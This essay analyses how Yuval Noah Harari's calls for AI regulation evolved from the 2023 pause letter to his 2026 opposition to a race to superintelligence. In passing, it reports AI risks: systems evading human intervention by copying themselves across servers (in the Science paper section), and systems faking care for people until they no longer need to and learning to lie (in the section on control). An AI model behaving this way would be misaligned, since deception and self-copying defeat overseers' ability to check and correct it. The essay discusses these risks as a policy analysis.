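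Harari's call for an institution that watches AI and responds to problems as they arise is in some tension with his disclosure rule, which is a specific law written in advance. It was still reasonable to want both, since nobody needs to predict AI's future to know that impersonation is harmful. His proposal for an FDA for AI is harder to reconcile with his later view, because the agency would have to declare products safe before release, and he had come to doubt that anyone could.

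### The Science paper

Harari's most detailed position is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in the journal Science that he wrote with 24 co-authors. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) describe it as a short consensus paper, so it is a good guide to what Harari was willing to endorse, but not to what he would have written alone.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress," a 2024 paper Harari co-wrote, calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Only an estimated 1% to 3% of publications on AI concern safety, according to the paper. The proposal sets a figure for the minimum investment Harari had suggested in Geneva, but it would not necessarily slow AI development. A company that doubled its total budget could spend a third of it on safety and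 ethical use and still spend more than before on making its systems powerful.

The rules on halting are stricter and apply to "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as autonomous systems that could escape human control. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to license the development of these systems, limit their autonomy in important social roles, and halt their development and deployment "in response to worrying capabilities". These measures would last until adequate protections were ready. They also want requirements to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and to relax if progress slows.

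Developers would have the burden of proving that a system will stay within acceptable limits. Like makers of aircraft and medical devices, they would have to produce a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Governments would set the limits, have experts check the argument, and hold the developer liable if its claims proved false. Outside auditors would get deep access to a model from the start of its development, not just before release.

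All this depends on the phrase "worrying capabilities", for which the paper gives no threshold. It lists examples of dangerous capabilities that auditors should look for, including self-replication, breaking into computer systems, help with weapons or pandemic pathogens, and large-scale persuasion. But without a threshold, regulators could disagree, for example, about whether AI's later victory over champion debaters is grounds for a halt or just shows that a chatbot is fluent.

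### The demands compared

| Proposal | What it restricts | Who acts | For how long | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All labs, or governments if the labs fail to agree quickly | At least six months | No stated test, though labs and experts would write safety protocols in the meantime |
| Economist essay, April 2023 | Public release of powerful AI tools | Companies, with an agency like the FDA | No fixed period | The tool passes its safety checks |
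| Ban on fake humans, 2023 and 2024 | AI that passes as a person | Governments, with prison as a possible penalty | Permanently | Nothing, but an AI that identifies itself may talk freely |
| Science paper, May 2024 | Development and deployment of exceptionally capable systems | Governments | No fixed period | Adequate protections are ready |

The Science paper is closer to the letter than the Economist essay is. It covers development and includes the letter's demands for audits, liability, safety funding and monitoring of computing power. The main difference is what triggers a halt. The letter would have stopped every lab at once from exceeding the power of one existing model, whatever the next model turned out to do. Bengio and colleagues would wait for evidence of danger or for a milestone. That is easier to defend politically, because a government that expects slow progress can accept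 it too. But it depends on noticing the danger in time, and they concede that current tests cannot reliably rule out dangerous capabilities.

Between signing the letter and publishing the paper, Harari mostly asked for less than either document did. In July 2023 he told Fridman that he was not advocating a ban, and that how people deploy AI mattered most, "not so much" how they develop it. When Fridman later raised AI safety in the same conversation, Harari didn't mention the letter. He was more definite at the UN that month. The Sociable quotes him as saying that the crucial thing was "to slow down deployment — not development", because the arms race made development very hard to stop. He compared a sophisticated AI in a laboratory to a dangerous virus in a laboratory, and said there was "a margin of safety there".

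Some of his reasons support only this weaker demand. A chatbot that stays in the lab cannot flood public debate, form intimate relationships with voters or pass as human on social media. If these were the only dangers, a pause in training would be the wrong remedy, since it would leave GPT-4 and less powerful models in public use.

His other reasons suggest that training is itself dangerous. In the Economist essay he writes that nuclear weapons cannot invent more powerful ones, whereas AI can make more powerful AI. That could happen inside a company without any public release. His comparison to an alien fleet also suggests danger before release, because the threat he describes there is losing control of the planet, and a system capable of taking control might do so while still in the lab. In the paper Harari later signed, Bengio and colleagues list ways an autonomous system could evade human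 intervention, including copying itself across server networks, and they ask for security strong enough to keep out state-level hackers. Viruses can leak from laboratories too, which is why the most dangerous research needs permission before it begins. Harari claimed only that an AI in the lab was "less dangerous", which does not contradict the paper, but the difference in danger shrinks as systems become more capable.

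Harari's favourite reason for a pause was the need for time. At the CogX Festival in London in September 2023, he compared current AI to an amoeba that could become a *Tyrannosaurus rex* within 10 or 20 years, Fortune (2023) reported. In April he had suggested 40 years, so the figure is rhetorical. To people who said that earlier technologies had turned out well in the end, he replied that "in the end is not good enough". He said industrial societies had tried imperialism, communism and fascism on the way, and he did not want to repeat such experiments with AI.

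Releasing AI systems more slowly would give people time to get used to each one. But if labs kept training at full speed, the gap between the systems people knew and those still in the labs would keep growing, and the next release would be a bigger shock. Someone who mainly wants time to adapt therefore has a reason to slow training as well.

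## From a pause to opposing a race to superintelligence, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 Harari published *Nexus*, a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI. Its main claim about AI is that AI is an agent rather than a tool, because it can make decisions itself. This claim underlies most of what he has said about AI since, including his case against superintelligence.

### AI as an agent

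In *Nexus*, Harari treats earlier information technologies as links between people. A printing press can print a million copies of a pamphlet, but people have to write it and decide to print it. An AI can write the pamphlet and choose who sees it, so Harari counts it as a new member of the network. Gardels introduces this idea with the phrase "an alien agent" in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book.

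Harari explains the difference with a few stock examples. He said in El País's *'AI could be a great manipulative psychopath'* (2026) that a knife cannot decide whether to cut salad or murder someone, and that nuclear energy does not decide whether to generate electricity or destroy a city. His example of an agent is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by inventing a new way to play.

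AlphaGo is not enough to prove Harari's claim that AI is an agent rather than a tool. It found moves that no human had taught it, but its engineers had given it the goal of winning at Go, and it could not have decided to lose or to play chess. It chose only the means to that goal, whereas a knife that chose between making salad and committing murder would be choosing its own ends. A critic can therefore accept Harari's account of AlphaGo and still call AI an unusually inventive tool whose owners decide what it is for. The critic might add that calling AI an "agent" suits those owners, because it lets them blame the machine for what their instructions caused.

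*Nexus* contains a better example. In 2016 and 2017, Facebook's algorithms promoted posts that spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. The company had set them the goal of keeping users engaged, and outrage did that well. No executive chose this method. The algorithms found it while pursuing an ordinary commercial goal, so a system can be dangerous without having goals of its own. The executives were still responsible, since they set the goal and could have changed it. Harari can accept that, because an employer may be liable for what an employee decides to do at work, and he wants AI companies to be liable for the damage their products cause.

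The distinction also matters for policy because rules about knives can focus on the people who hold them, but if a system picks its own methods, someone has to examine the system too.

### The appeals of 2025

Harari's advice in March 2025 was the headline of The Week's *'India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans'* (2025), so he was not urging every country to hold back. Another serious competitor would normally speed up a race, unless it set out to build something different.

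That September he was one of 18 drafters of an appeal that described what that something different might be. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (Benanti, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) was addressed from Rome to Pope Leo XIV and world leaders. It called for no development of superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and controllably and the public had clearly consented. It also called for a binding international treaty and a rule that AI can never be a legal person. The appeal is better evidence of Harari's views than the pause letter, which he signed but did not write.

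Later that month he signed a call for "red lines", meaning prohibitions on what AI may do and what people may do with it. The organisers' page, Global Call for AI Red Lines, lists him as a signatory and quotes his comment that with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes". He again reasoned that AI is an agent that can make decisions, invent ideas and escape human control.

The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026 but did not say what those should be, which is probably why OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, could sign too. The organisers offered examples without endorsing any. One was a ban on AI that passes as human, which Harari had wanted since 2023. Another was a ban on using AI to manipulate large populations when it persuades better than human experts. AI has since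 beaten champion debaters, which meets the condition on persuasion, but it has not yet been used to manipulate people on that scale.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, launched its next major appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. Harari signed this one as well. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed.

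Harari's comment appears in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), whose web page carries a later date than the launch. He wrote that superintelligence "would likely break the very operating system of human civilization" and was "completely unnecessary", because "controllable AI tools" could deliver AI's benefits more safely. He had used almost the same metaphor in April 2023, but about chatbots already on the market rather than a system that did not yet exist.

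Harari's praise for tools seems to conflict with his claim that AI is not one. They are consistent if the claim describes what the labs are building and the praise describes what he would like them to build instead. The Rome appeal's principle headed "AI as a Tool, Not an Authority" is clearly a demand rather than a description.

The pause letter set its limit at an existing model, GPT-4, so the leading lab would have had to hold back its next model at once. The prohibition sets a much higher limit, superintelligence, so a lab could sign the statement and immediately start training its next model. But the prohibition has no expiry date. It would last until there was a scientific consensus, while the pause would have ended after six months.

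The signatories do not say how either condition would be tested, including how many scientists make a consensus or whether a poll would be enough to show public support. Alongside the statement, the institute published a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but he seems to have got that number by subtracting the 5% who supported the unregulated status quo. That figure would include anyone who disliked the status quo but did not oppose the race.

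The ceiling is also vague. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks, while the statement's preamble describes AI that significantly outperforms them at *essentially all*. A system that beat everyone at two thirds of such tasks would be illegal under the first definition and legal under the second. Developers may not know what a model can do until they have trained it, so a regulator enforcing the prohibition would have to stop them before they reached superintelligence, probably by limiting computing power. That would look much like the training pause proposed in 2023.

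Perhaps for this reason, people disagreed about how to describe the statement. Stuart Russell, who signed both documents, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) called it a pause. Russell's description is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition", though he is right that developers could end the prohibition by showing that their work was safe, much as a drug company does with a new drug.

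The institute's next broad appeal, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, came out in March 2026. It repeats both conditions on superintelligence, rejects legal personhood for AI and requires AI to identify itself as artificial. Harari has argued for all of this, but he is not on the organisers' list of endorsers, which includes Tristan Harris, his co-author on the Times essay.

### The statements of 2026

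Harari asked leaders at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026 whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property, sue and enjoy free speech. The transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) does not include a call for a pause. Many countries already recognise corporations as legal persons, New Zealand recognises some rivers and India recognises some gods, but humans make the decisions for all of them. An AI could soon run a corporation without any human. If the United States allowed that, Harari argued, other countries would have to admit the AI-run companies or cut themselves off from American finance.

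A government could easily refuse to grant AIs legal personhood, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But a human director could still sign whatever an AI recommended. Harari described the temptation to do so when he asked whether an investor would follow the advice of a likeable human or of an AI with better results. When the moderator, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, asked what boundaries he would like to see, he talked about the power of words and proposed no boundaries.

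He also likened leaders who want AI to fight their wars to Vortigern, a fifth-century king of the Britons. In a story Harari called part myth and part history, Vortigern hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries, who defeated his enemies and then took the country. In July, Harari gave El País a modern version, in which an AI weapon on a drone chooses which building to hit and might also invent a new weapon.

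In August he talked to Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist. In InoSMI's Russian translation, *ИИ нас победит* ("AI will defeat us", 2026), he says that AI will take over within ten years if people keep accelerating its development. The headline omits that condition. Harari did not think the takeover was inevitable, and he called it irresponsible to tell people that it was. He was criticizing Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter with him in 2023 and now said, in Harari's account, that nobody could do anything about it. Harari thought it made no sense for Musk to predict an AI takeover in ten years and also worry about a civil war in Britain in twenty. Someone unsure about the takeover could reasonably worry about the war, but it is fair to ask why someone who expects a takeover so soon spends his time on anything else.

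The clearest exchange about a pause came on 5 October at the Union Chapel in London, when Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, asked Harari whether AI development should be stopped or paused. "This is obviously not what we advocate," he replied, according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), because AI can do a lot of good in medicine, transport and schools. He added, "But don't race to superintelligence." He said people could concentrate on putting existing AIs to good use, and he called the race unsafe and "ideological, almost religious". He did not explain who "we" were. Ressa had signed both the Rome appeal and the call for red lines, so he may have meant the people behind those. The published text is an edited extract, and the editors may have shortened his answer or cut a qualification.

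Six weeks later a Microsoft magazine published a conversation between Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to lead Microsoft's AI division. The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026) presents it as a discussion of whether vastly greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to understand.

### Can the less intelligent stay in control?

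Harari told Ressa that superintelligence in particular was something to fear because there was "no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one" in history or evolution. Chickens don't control humans, and he expected the gap between humans and AI to be at least as big as the one between chickens and humans.

Taken literally, this is false. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it can make a dog bite. Babies control much of their parents' day, and many rulers have given orders to cleverer scientists. Harari could answer that none of these is the kind of control that matters. The virus can control the dog in only one way and can't adapt if that fails. The scientists need a salary, fear prison and are only slightly cleverer than the ruler. People controlling a superintelligence would need to stop it from doing what it wanted even after it had thought of ways around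 them.

The example of babies is harder to dismiss, since parents are far more intelligent than a baby and serve it because they want to. Humans train AI systems, so they have some influence over what those systems will want, whereas chickens had no part in designing humans. The lack of a precedent is therefore weak evidence, because no creature has ever built one more intelligent than itself.

But that influence helps only if the builders can tell whether it has worked. A system that only pretended to care about people might behave exactly like one that did care, until it no longer needed to pretend. Harari said at Davos that AIs had already learned to lie, and the organisers of the red lines call write that some advanced systems have behaved deceptively. The objection shows that control might be possible, but nobody should rely on it until the builders can check whether it has worked.

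Another gap in the argument is that intelligence alone may not bring control. Harari himself told the Davos audience that humans took over the world because language let huge numbers of strangers cooperate. If so, a brilliant AI without money, allies or access to machines would control very little. He would reply that an AI with a command of language can recruit allies, which was the argument of the Times essay.

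If Harari means that a less intelligent being could never control a more intelligent one, scientists could never honestly agree that superintelligence was controllable, and the prohibition he signed would be permanent. If he means only that it hasn't happened yet, which is much easier to defend, his claim supports the condition as written, which is to wait until scientists know how to control superintelligence.

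### Did he change his mind?

Harari's answer to Ressa can look like a retreat. He had signed a letter with "pause" in its title, and three and a half years later he said a pause was obviously not what he advocated. He was also content for people to use existing AIs, many of them far more powerful than GPT-4. The labs had built these without the pause or the shared safety protocols the letter demanded. On this reading, he accepted each new generation of AI once it arrived and objected to the next one instead.

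Harari's position arguably stayed consistent. Ressa's question was about AI development as a whole, which the letter exempted from the pause. In the letter's closing lines, the Future of Life Institute looked forward to "a long AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems they already had and society would get time to adapt. Harari's advice in London, to use existing AIs and not race to the next thing, was nearly the same. He had also never campaigned in his own name for the six-month pause, and in 2024 he dismissed the demand as a "PR trick".

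Continuity in Harari's views better explains his choice of words, but the threshold for what he wants stopped has risen considerably, from any system more powerful than GPT-4 to superintelligence. He now asks for less than the letter did in the short run but more in the long run, because a prohibition with no end date is a bigger demand than a six-month pause.

Harari's position has become stricter since 2023. In the summer of that year he wanted to slow the deployment of AI but not its development, which he did not expect anyone to stop. By 2025 he was calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and in 2026 he criticised Musk for treating an AI takeover as inevitable. Harari had once been fairly fatalistic about AI development himself, though never as fatalistic as Musk.

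It is unclear how much Harari wants the labs to give up. If they only looked for good uses for existing AIs, they would stop training more capable ones, which would be a longer halt than the one the letter called for. But he told Ressa only that people "can focus" on existing AIs, which is a suggestion, not a limit. Labs approach superintelligence one model at a time, and Harari does not say in any of these statements which model they should stop at.
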